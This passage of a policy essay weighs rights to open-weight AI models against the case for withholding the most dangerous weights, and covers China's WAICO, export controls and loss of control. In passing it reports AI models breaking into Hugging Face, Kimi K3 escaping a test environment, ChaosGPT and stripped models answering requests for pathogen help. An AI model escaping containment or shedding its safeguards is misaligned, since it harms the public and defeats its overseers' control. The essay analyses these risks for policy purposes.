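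The first document in this record to address AI is China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which states one government's position. In it, China proclaimed that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and called for AI technologies to be made publicly available on open-source terms. It also called for assistance to developing countries, in a line that Cheung and Wang quote. China then sponsored General Assembly resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted by consensus in July 2024. The resolution encourages governments to help developing countries build their AI capacity, but it is a recommendation and does not entitle any country to a model. The Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly adopted that September, bears most directly on this dispute. It counts open AI models among "digital public goods", on condition that they comply with the law and do no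 harm. The compact does not bind states either, and its condition is compatible with both sides' positions.

Ninety countries, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed the cautiously worded New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), they recognise the importance of affordable "access to AI resources" and say that "open-source AI applications" can help "where appropriate". An application is a program built on a model, so a government could honour that sentence without supporting the release of any model weights. The declaration also takes note of a charter on spreading AI resources more democratically, which it describes as "voluntary and non-binding".

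The South Centre went much further at the Geneva meeting, which delegations from 163 countries attended. It said technology transfer in AI "should be mandated" and called for more finance, including a proposed Global Fund on AI, and the promotion of open-source systems. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the co-chairs recorded calls for investment in computing power, data and skills, and stressed the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as access to it. Neither the summary nor the South Centre's request obliges countries to transfer technology.

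Xi's speech in Shanghai set out a policy of encouraging "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and made some specific promises. Over five years, he said, China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training, set up cooperation centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and enable thirty countries to use a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. He did not promise any models. He had little need to, since Chinese companies were already publishing them for their own reasons, but their practice is not a government commitment.

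### From a right to development to a right to a model

In *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) make the most direct attempt to bridge this gap. They argue that closing the AI divide is a duty of international cooperation under Articles 2(1) and 15 of the covenant, not an act of charity. They would judge arrangements by how benefits and costs are distributed, whether poorer countries have a voice in technical standards, and whether those countries gain capacity. Their list of policy tools includes open-weight models, phased access to computing power, mixed public and private finance, and data centres near renewable energy.

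Open weights are on the list as a tool, and a duty to cooperate leaves states some choice about which tools to use. A government that paid for data centres and training could plausibly say it had met its duty without releasing a model.

A developing country that claims a right to the weights of a particular closed model would have to pass several tests, and it is unlikely to pass them all. It must show that its development depends on AI, which becomes easier to show every year. It must also show that hosted access is inadequate, and for court files or patients' records it may well succeed. It must then explain why it needs this model when it can download another that is a few months behind, which is much harder. Finally, it must identify someone who is obliged to provide the weights. The covenant binds states, but companies own most models, and Article 15 also protects authors' material interests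 in their scientific work. Article 4 lets states limit the covenant's rights by law to promote the general welfare, as long as the limits are compatible with the nature of those rights.

The right works better as a defence against interference than as a claim to be supplied with models. If a government stopped its companies from publishing a small translation model, or stopped foreigners from downloading one, it would block access to a benefit of science that costs almost nothing to share. It would need a good reason, and the restriction should go no further than that reason requires. The most defensible reading of Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is similar: a country may develop peaceful nuclear technology but cannot demand that others supply it.

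The reason for restricting the most capable models would be the danger to other people, including some in the countries that claim open models as a development right. Those people have a right to development too, and a cyberattack on their only hospital would undermine it. Human-rights law can require that the danger be real and the restriction proportionate to it, but it provides no way to determine how dangerous a given model is.

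### Whether the holder is a state or a person

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the right to technology belongs to states. The human-rights texts are less consistent about who holds the right. Article 15 protects "everyone". The 1986 declaration gives the right to "every human person and all peoples", but also gives states the right and duty to make development policy. The summit texts mostly refer to countries.

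Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, argues for open models from the individual's point of view. He trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, an American non-profit, and asks readers to picture a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest. If she uses a hosted model, her government can ask the company for a record of her questions. Paying for the service generally takes a credit card from a trusted bank, which billions of people lack. A model on her own laptop avoids both problems. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need, so she also needs a fairly good computer.

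A dissident's government may also want open models, but for opposite purposes. Gladstein points out that authoritarian states use AI for surveillance and censorship. If the right to open models belongs to the state, a ministry can receive the weights and decide who in the country may use them, which leaves the dissident no better off. She would have to hold the right herself, so that her government could not legitimately stop her from downloading the weights.

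When model weights are released publicly, the ministry and the dissident get the same file, so nobody has to choose between them. This helps explain how governments and their critics can both support open weights. If only vetted users could get models, whoever did the vetting would have to choose, and would probably favour the ministry. Officials can fill in an application and name their institution, but a dissident who applied would have to reveal the identity she most needs to hide.

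### What developers choose and what holds them back

In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Munga (2026) finds that African developers choose models for affordability, access and agency (control over what they build). She reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, compared with 83,000 derived from Google's models, but warns against reading this as a preference for China.

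Munga's best example is Sunflower, a Ugandan system for local languages. Its developer, Ernest Mwebaze, tested American and Chinese models. He told Xinhua that he chose Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to adapt. Sunflower now covers more than thirty languages and gives farmers weather updates and advice. According to Munga, he turned to Google's Gemma, another open-weight family, for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train, need less computing power to run and fit on phones. They can also learn speech, which matters where many people cannot read. He did not choose either family for being close to the frontier.

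*Closing the Adoption Gap*, Kapur and Rosenberg's July 2026 report for the American think tank New America, reaches a similar conclusion from interviews, surveys and case studies across the global South. It finds that adoption depends more on how well a system fits the institutions and routines around it than on its benchmark scores. The obstacles include scarce resources, limited state capacity and fragile institutions, which weigh most on people who were already excluded, particularly women. Scarcity has also made developers inventive, for instance in running models on local devices. Effoduh and colleagues point to a more basic shortage, noting that about 600 million Africans, or 43 per cent, had no electricity in 2022.

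Other surveys suggest that open models are less necessary. The venture firm Activate polled 244 Indian founders and developers, and Open Source For You's *India Talks Open Source But Runs On Closed AI APIs* reports that 74 per cent of deployments relied on closed Western models, while only 13 per cent of respondents built or used open weights. People who start companies in India can often afford a hosted model, so the result is weak evidence about Ugandan farmers. It does show that a large developing country can have an active AI industry that relies mostly on closed Western models.

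A worldwide survey of 1,494 developers by SlashData and Mozilla in May 2026 found that 79 per cent had adopted open models and 71 per cent had adopted closed ones. But open models reached production less often, at 51 per cent compared with 63 per cent for closed models. Closed models did better in large firms than in small ones, while open models did only slightly better. SlashData infers that money and in-house expertise do not explain the difference, and suggests that the tools and services around the model might.

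Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 per cent of traffic to ChatGPT, a hosted service, in April 2025, while middle-income countries accounted for more than 40 per cent, according to the World Bank. The bank advises most developing countries to adapt existing open-source systems, since they may not need to build foundation models (the large general models on which others build).

This is good evidence that people need cheap models they can adapt, along with electricity and trained staff, but weak evidence that they need the most capable weights. A survey of current uses could miss that need, though. A government trying to find vulnerabilities in its own networks before attackers do, or to support original research, has more use for a strong model than a farming service does.

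### The supplier's interest and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Sceptics reply that the development right is convenient for China, which supplies most of the open models. On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered there. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

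WAICO's objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services. Its main functions include harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting an "open-source ecosystem", according to RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched a decade ago to lend to developing countries. In their view, the bank offered finance and WAICO mainly offers models, but Chinese companies had released the models before WAICO existed. A country can download Kimi K3 without joining, so membership must offer something else, most likely cooperation projects and a say over standards.

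Critics worry about the standards, and one Chinese scholar has been frank about them. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, wrote with a co-author in June 2026 that countries which receive high-performing open models as a public good will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more durable and persuasive than exporting rules alone. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, sees a chance for Beijing to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while cheap, open American alternatives are scarce. She finds the offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts to found such bodies, but wants to see a broader range of members before she is convinced.

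China also has influence as Africa's largest bilateral creditor, and Ninsiima (2026), in *How China-Africa Relations Are Shaping the Geopolitics of AI*, considers the spread of Chinese models alongside China's interests in critical minerals and digital infrastructure. China's domestic motives for releasing open models are partly commercial and partly strategic. Cheung and Wang explain that open release lets developers abroad help improve Chinese models faster than China could with its own limited computing power, and gives Chinese chipmakers models to design for. A product director at Z.ai said the company had realised it could become famous by giving models away and still earn money from related services.

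None of this refutes the claim. The United States exported reactors when that suited its own policy, and Tarapur still produced electricity. A recipient should worry more about what the supplier can do to it later than about the supplier's motives, and a downloaded model gives the supplier less power than reactor fuel does. China cannot take back Mwebaze's copy of Qwen, and he could move to an American model when it suited his work better. This counts against Zhang's prediction, at least where developers depend only on the model. Leaving would be harder for a government that had also borrowed for Chinese data centres and written Chinese standards into its procurement rules.

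An open model's weights can reflect the rules of the country where it was developed. Chinese regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models often avoid or slant subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Fine-tuning can change some of this, but only if the user notices it. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, questions China's promise to respect other cultures. Taiwan is building a language model on its own government data and minority languages to depend less on Chinese models, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

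A larger weakness is that nobody has promised to release the next model. None of the functions that RCC lists would oblige a Chinese company to keep publishing its models, and Chinese officials have already discussed limits on the most advanced ones with several companies. Europeans face the same risk. The blogger consensusdrift, in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, counts six national model projects built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones, and points out that others may have to look elsewhere if Meta stops releasing its best weights. Meta's AI chief has said that its recent model Muse Spark is "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form, after safety reviews that covered biological, chemical and cyber capabilities as well as loss of control.

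## The case for withholding the most capable weights

Meta made that decision about its own model and can reverse it. Some people instead want a rule barring all developers from publishing the weights of models above a certain level of danger. Few of them object to open models as such. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". The rule is meant for models that could help someone disable a country's hospitals or make a pathogen.

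### The argument from irreversibility

The argument has four factual premises, a judgement about risk and a conclusion:

1. Some models can materially help people cause mass harm, or soon will.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can undo the model's protections.
3. A developer cannot recall weights it has released.
4. Nobody can monitor all the copies or stop them from running.
5. This combination creates more risk than people should have to accept for the benefits of open release.
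6. Therefore developers should not release the weights of models above some level of danger.

Evidence could refute any of the first four premises. The fifth concerns how much risk is acceptable, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about it. The conclusion does not follow without the fifth premise, because being unable to recall something is not enough reason to withhold it. Hardly anyone wants to stop printing chemistry textbooks, for example, even though they cannot be recalled either.

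The best evidence of dangerous ability comes from hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that Z.ai's model can build a complete software attack without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its protections 64 to 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the American government's testers also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. It is less clear whether this amounts to mass harm. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the predicted disaster did not follow the model's release, but became more nervous after a surge of newly disclosed software flaws in October.

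A biological attack could kill far more people. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while a defence would take years to deploy even in the best case. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading developers and government testing institutes now treat an AI-assisted terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, as a credible concern.

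Removing a model's protections takes little skill or money. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, found thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced models on Hugging Face. A criminal need not do the work, because a professional team can strip a model and republish it for ordinary users to download, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told a stripped Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, but MacCarthy does not report whether the answer would have worked.

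Developers can protect a model more durably by keeping dangerous material out of its training data, because a few steps of fine-tuning cannot reactivate knowledge the model never had. But Tse and colleagues note that a user can still give the finished model the missing information.

Open release has been called "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once released. Waiting keeps both options available, but people who would have used the model go without it in the meantime, and some of their losses are permanent too.

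The release of a model's weights can't be undone, and this matters more because the model's abilities can grow afterward. A commenter on the 2025 essay *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* gave the example of Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. By early 2025, anyone could cheaply fine-tune it on a thousand worked examples to reason at length, which nobody could do when it came out. Tests before release therefore measure only what people can get the model to do at the time. Hacking is a partial exception to this growing danger, because an old model finds fewer vulnerabilities as defenders patch their software.

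The premise about monitoring is too strong for the largest models. Kimi K3 needs dozens of AI chips, and MacCarthy points out that people usually get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, both of which governments can reach. The cost of hardware restricts some crimes more than others. Running thousands of hacking agents takes a data centre, but another commenter on the essay observed that producing clear instructions for a weapon takes very little computing.

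### How much risk to accept

Many developers and officials judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international scientific review, warns that small increases can add up. If each of ten successive releases made an attack 5 per cent more likely than the one before, each might look acceptable, but together they would make the attack about 63 per cent more likely.

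The blogger Scott Alexander accepts much of the factual case but would not restrict open models yet. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he argues that governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly to the first small one, so campaigners should press for early action only where waiting for that first disaster would be too late. He expects criminals with open models to do billions of dollars of damage, after which governments would step in. He also expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack would probably be small. He concedes that such attacks are rare enough, and progress fast enough, that none might happen between those two points.

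His argument has a further problem because published weights cannot be recalled. A ban after the first attack could stop the next release, but attackers would still have every model published before it. That might be tolerable if danger rose gradually from one release to the next, but it would be much worse after a sudden jump in ability, such as the one AISI recorded among closed models in April.

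Amodei asks for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says he has never advocated a ban on open ones. But mandatory testing is closer to a ban than it sounds, because a test without consequences would change little. MacCarthy argues that a review is effective only if the government bans models that fail it. Tse and colleagues would likewise suspend a release that crossed a "red line", such as a specified level of help with a biological attack.

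Each developer currently decides for itself which models are safe to release. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it fine-tuned a copy for malicious tasks and concluded that the model posed no greater danger than others already available. Petropoulos and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks but presented no comparable tests. They argue that without better protections and shared standards, each such release is an "uncontrolled experiment on the public".

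### The argument from loss of control

The risks discussed so far involve criminals, but people could also lose control of a model without any criminal involvement, and someone would then have to stop it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated the rogue model. An open model can't be shut down this way because many operators hold copies, they may not know of one another, and none of them could turn off anyone else's copy.

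The AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in a crisis. Zvi Mowshowitz supports the bill in *AI #179 Part 2*, but notes that it covers only hosted models and that open-weight models "cannot have a kill switch".

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* argues that most research on controlling AI assumes an operator who wants to keep control and will take basic precautions, but some operators will not. In April 2023 an anonymous developer set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage, but a more capable model might, and the essay finds no technical remedy or workable regulation for that case. A sequel, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, similarly objects that Amodei's proposed defences mostly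 assume bad actors do not have the weights.

Many researchers reply that loss of control is mainly a problem for the leading laboratories. Their closed models are stronger, so dangerous behaviour should appear in them first, giving the world some months to prepare before open models caught up. Alexander adds that if the closed models were under control by then, they could help with the defence. A researcher who commented on the original essay similarly argued that the world is better off if the more powerful developers control their models, even when others do not.

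The essay gives four reasons to doubt that the warning would work. A laboratory might hide what it had seen, experts might disagree about whether it was serious, another developer might publish a similar model anyway, and governments have not committed to intervening. The Hugging Face break-in is a partial test. The public learned of it within weeks, which counts against the worry about concealment. But developers still released the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 that summer, so the warning did not stop open releases. K3 also had a minor escape from a test environment, although MacCarthy says it did not intrude on anyone else's systems.

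Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they find "no substantial evidence" that it does so. Z.ai, which publishes open models and helped write the framework, has an interest in that finding. Still, the known break-ins involved closed models, and no known case has depended on the number of copies. The argument from loss of control is therefore a forecast about stronger models, and for now it supports a limit on release less firmly than the argument from misuse does. The reply that closed models come first and so give a few months' notice is also incomplete, because nobody has shown that a few months would be enough.

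### Whether the poorest are most exposed

Equity is another reason for caution. A country with few security specialists and old, unpatched software would struggle to contain a wave of automated attacks. An engineered disease would do the most damage where hospitals are already full and vaccines arrive last. If so, the countries that claim open models as a development right would suffer most from their misuse. Özcan and colleagues make the general point that without investment in safety, "accessibility risks turning into exposure".

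In a more exact version of this argument, Tse and colleagues consider a release unacceptable when its danger exceeds what the receiving society can absorb, which depends on factors such as its cyber defences and whether its laboratories screen DNA orders. The same model can therefore be acceptable in one society and unacceptable in another, but released weights reach every society at once. A developer that set its limit by the defences of Beijing or San Francisco would expose places with weaker defences, though Tse and colleagues do not spell this out.

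Direct evidence is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites findings that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data, including many spoken in the global South. It also calls for more research on how risks differ between regions, particularly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Cybercrime might follow the opposite pattern, since thieves prefer richer targets and a clinic that keeps paper records is hard to hack. The claim is more convincing for epidemics, which spread across borders.

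Withholding weights could also deprive poorer countries of a means of defence. A local security team can run an open model on its own network without asking a foreign company, as Hugging Face's investigators did with GLM-5.2. Closed models can protect outsiders too. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to its Claude Mythos Preview, and the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Everyone who uses that software benefits if they install the repairs, but the most exposed institutions are often the slowest to do so.

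The equity argument also has a political weakness. Most countries have no leading AI laboratory, as Johanna Costigan points out in DigiChina's forum, so they seldom decide what anyone releases. Others cite these countries' vulnerability as a reason to withhold weights, while the South Centre, which does speak for developing countries, has asked for more open-source AI. That is a good reason to distrust a threshold drawn up in California on Africa's behalf. Yet nobody consulted African governments before publishing Kimi K3 either, and their citizens bear whatever risk it carries. Withholding a model would leave most of these countries' vulnerability in place, so anyone who cites it should also be willing to give them a say over the threshold and to pay for better hospital networks and disease surveillance.

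### Concern in China

The view also has support outside the West. Xi called for AI laws and risk monitoring at a Politburo session in 2025, according to a state-media summary translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*. On 8 July 2026 he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword" (Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026)). In his Shanghai speech nine days later, he said that AI must always remain under human control and called for better measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, believes this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically.

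Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, explains that Chinese officials also use "loss of control" for factory systems going wrong or for a state losing control of a technology. He reads the line about human control more literally, because it repeats a standard formula that dates from a 2021 government document on AI ethics. Xi encouraged open source in the same speech, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights but has not, which suggests that officials considered the risk of the releases so far acceptable. That may change, as the limits now under discussion would restrict access from overseas, according to Chen, Hall and Baptista. Arcesati cannot tell whether officials fear misaligned AI or leaks of Chinese know-how.

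Chinese specialists are more explicit about release. Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and at Z.ai. When Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights in August, Concordia's Gabriel Wagner told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for a delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that nobody can recall released weights, and it lists the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng among its authors.

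### The charge of commercial self-interest

Closed laboratories sell access to their models, and a free model that is nearly as good threatens their prices. Critics therefore suspect that warnings about open weights are meant to protect sales. The suspicion intensified in July 2026, when American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models and Microsoft organised a letter defending open weights. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 companies among the signatories. The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe either, since they can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), OpenAI and Google signed too, which left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three depend on.

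Amodei answered that he opposed a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models because it would shield Anthropic from competition and do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The tests he wants would apply to Anthropic's own models and exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. This is a fair reply to the accusation that he wants a ban, but he still has a conflict of interest. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China and stop Chinese firms from training on the outputs of American models. He defends both measures on national security grounds, and both would hold back Anthropic's competitors.

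Mowshowitz answers that free models increase demand for Nvidia's chips, which it sells to whoever runs the models, and that neither Nvidia nor Microsoft has offered to give away its own most valuable software. Signing the letter is also weak evidence of what a company believes. OpenAI signed it, but only weeks later, in August, its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts.

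Both sides have money at stake, so their motives cannot settle whether the premises are true. Warnings from people who gain nothing by them, or who lose by them, are more useful. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a growing risk that open models will spread among malicious non-state groups while policy lags behind. Z.ai, which built its reputation on giving models away, put its name to a framework stating that users can strip a model's protections and that nobody can reverse a release. That is stronger evidence than the same statement from Anthropic.

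The signatories' complaint about hidden failures is still valid. A laboratory can keep its weights from the public and still show them to independent examiners. A laboratory that asks competitors to withhold their weights has little excuse for refusing such an examination.

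## The case that restriction would fail, and what governments have tried

Some opponents of restriction argue that withholding weights would fail. They claim no right to open models and accept that the strongest ones can be dangerous. But they predict that people turned away by one supplier would go to another that monitors them less, that defenders would have weaker tools, and that power would be concentrated in the few companies that still had the best models. The United States and China have both written controls on model weights since January 2025, and their experience provides some evidence on these predictions.

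### The argument from displacement

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives the fullest version of the claim that restriction moves risk instead of reducing it. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes about countries that cannot train a leading model. If they cannot download one either, he expects some people to use AI through informal channels, others to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and others to turn to providers that Western regulators cannot reach. The authorities would then see less of what people were doing.

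Gomes takes his evidence from related problems. By December 2025 American prosecutors had broken up a network that smuggled at least 160 million dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips in eight months. At roughly 30,000 dollars a chip, that is more than 5,000 chips, or about eighty clusters of the smallest size Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These findings show that people get around rules, but not what happens when a developer withholds weights, because the smugglers diverted goods already on sale and the employees used services open to everyone else.

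An attacker who cannot get the strongest model remains just as dangerous only if another supplier offers an equally strong one. If the next best model is a year older, the restriction has partly worked, even if every user has switched. The displacement argument therefore depends on how many suppliers there are and how much their models differ in capability. In late 2026 it is strong against an American restriction, since a ban on publishing weights in the United States would remove Amazon's Ergo and leave the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro available to everyone. It is weaker against a Chinese restriction, because without Chinese releases the best open-weight model would have been Ergo, and the lag behind closed models in early December would have been almost three months longer.

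Gomes does not conclude that every restriction fails. He expects that a government that restricted weights but subsidised the use of monitored cloud services would keep more people where someone can audit them, although determined evaders would still leave. He objects to refusing access without offering an alternative. He would prefer wide release, with controls built into the chips that run the models.

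He also argues that withholding weights would not fully solve the problem, because researchers have removed a closed model's safeguards too. They did so by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents. But unlike the developer of a downloaded model, OpenAI can screen customers' training data or close the service.

### Defenders and concentrated power

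Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of 24 July, concedes that a developer loses control of weights it publishes and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. It adds that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

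Most of the signatories would gain from open weights. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell AI chips, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent them out. Hugging Face and Together AI host open models, and Meta and Mistral have published their own. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backs start-ups that would otherwise pay closed laboratories for access. DoorDash and Pinterest mostly want cheap AI. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell cyber defence, so they know what defenders need and also profit from supplying it. The letter is about American leadership and does not mention developing countries.

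The argument about defenders has one good supporting example, Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also favours a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely. But the investigators needed a model that would assist with the work and that they could run privately, and a developer could have supplied one without publishing it. That solution would work better for a well-known company than for a provincial hospital, whose one network technician a vetting programme might never reach.

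The point about concentration is harder to dispute. If three companies supply the best models, a fault or a political decision at any of them affects many users. Open weights solve this problem for the model but not for computing power, which is also concentrated. Gomes cites an estimate that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent. Several of the companies that control this capacity signed the letter.

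Concentration also determines who can study the risks. A Brookings essay on AI safety research in Africa explains that outsiders with access to a model can examine its behaviour and fine-tune it to be safer. African teams could test models in languages that developers neglect. One researcher, Sienka Dounia, told the essay's author that developers were sceptical when he asked for access. A rule against publishing weights would leave more people having to ask developers for access.

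But the essay's main argument is that openness is not enough. Developers alone still decide what to share, and most African researchers lack the hardware to use it. Among data scientists on the African platform Zindi, 1 per cent owned graphics processors, 4 per cent paid for them in the cloud, and the rest relied on ordinary laptops or free online tools. The essay recommends research networks that pool resources, and suggests that African governments negotiate for model access in international agreements. These researchers would lose something under restriction, but for now they could make little use of the largest models even if every developer published them.

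### Where a control can still act

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work on open-weight models only at the right chokepoints. The four main candidates follow, in roughly the order a model reaches them.

Before publication, one known company holds the weights, so a government can require it to register the model, test it or obtain a licence. Refusing the licence keeps the weights from everyone, including people who could run the model on a powerful laptop without a data centre, and no later control reaches as far. Requiring a licence to publish resembles censorship, however, and may be unconstitutional in the United States. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the source code of encryption software is protected speech. That precedent may not extend to weights, because nobody can read a list of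 trillions of them the way programmers read source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and advises building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

Export licensing is also a poor fit for public release because exporters must know their customers. An article in Just Security points out that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access, and that licensing would do little about domestic misuse.

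Once the developer uploads the weights, a government can pressure the hosting platform. Hugging Face can remove a model, delete versions stripped of their protections, or require users to identify themselves. These measures stop casual users, but anyone who already has the file can still upload it elsewhere. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies continued to spread. Platform action may have some effect within an hour of a release, but after a month it mostly inconveniences people who obey the law.

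Controls on chips affect what people can do with a model's weights. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, and very few companies can make the best ones. Limiting their sale slows the training of future models and makes the largest existing ones harder to run, but it does not affect the use of models small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

Gomes favours going further by adding a tamper-resistant processor that could prove certain facts about a chip's use, such as that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without revealing anything else. The chip would need periodic reauthorisation, which could take place offline, and would lose some capability if its owner missed a deadline. The proposal has large practical gaps. Most hardware lacks these mechanisms, chips already in use will keep working for years, and Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC would have to cooperate. Developing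 countries might also ask who could switch off their data centres.

The last point of control is the cloud provider that rents out chips for running the largest models. The provider knows who is paying, can ask what the computing is for, and can close the account. Truth on the Market argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. But customers can avoid a strict provider by using one in another country or buying their own hardware. American lawmakers have tried to extend chip controls to foreigners who rent chips remotely. *AI export controls need a touchup not an overhaul*, published by Tech Policy Press, warns that broad controls may encourage people to seek out lenient jurisdictions and leave governments knowing less about where models go.

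Chip and cloud controls therefore work best against misuse that needs a lot of computing power. Preventing other misuse depends almost entirely on whether developers decide to publish a model's weights.

### American controls and proposals

The Commerce Department issued the first American control on model weights, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, in January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. The framework limited exports of advanced chips and required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It exempted 18 close allies, none of them African. According to the Brookings essay, African governments were likely to have trouble meeting the licensing conditions.

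The rule did not cover published weights. American export regulations generally exclude information that anyone can obtain, and the department judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. It also tied the control on closed models to the state of open ones. A closed model weaker than the best open-weight model needed no licence, since there was little point in restricting it when anyone could download a better one. *The open weight paradox*, a LessWrong essay unrelated to Gomes's paper, observes that the exemption left most open development outside the system. The link to open models also meant that every strong open release, including a Chinese one, would have loosened the American control.

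Donald Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The rule provides little evidence about whether licensing weights works, because companies never had to comply with most of it. Its fate shows that a change of government can quickly undo such a system, and that the US administration, as well as countries in the lower tiers, objected to the ranking.

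In the summer of 2026, soon after a short-lived order on foreigners' use of two hosted Anthropic models, debate in Washington turned to Chinese models that anyone could download. Lawfare describes a proposal to make companies liable for hosting them, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying sanctions were "on the table". The argument from displacement is most convincing against measures like these, which act after publication and mainly bind people who obey American law. A start-up in Ohio would lose a cheap model and a security team might lose a useful tool, while a criminal gang would download the same weights from a server abroad.

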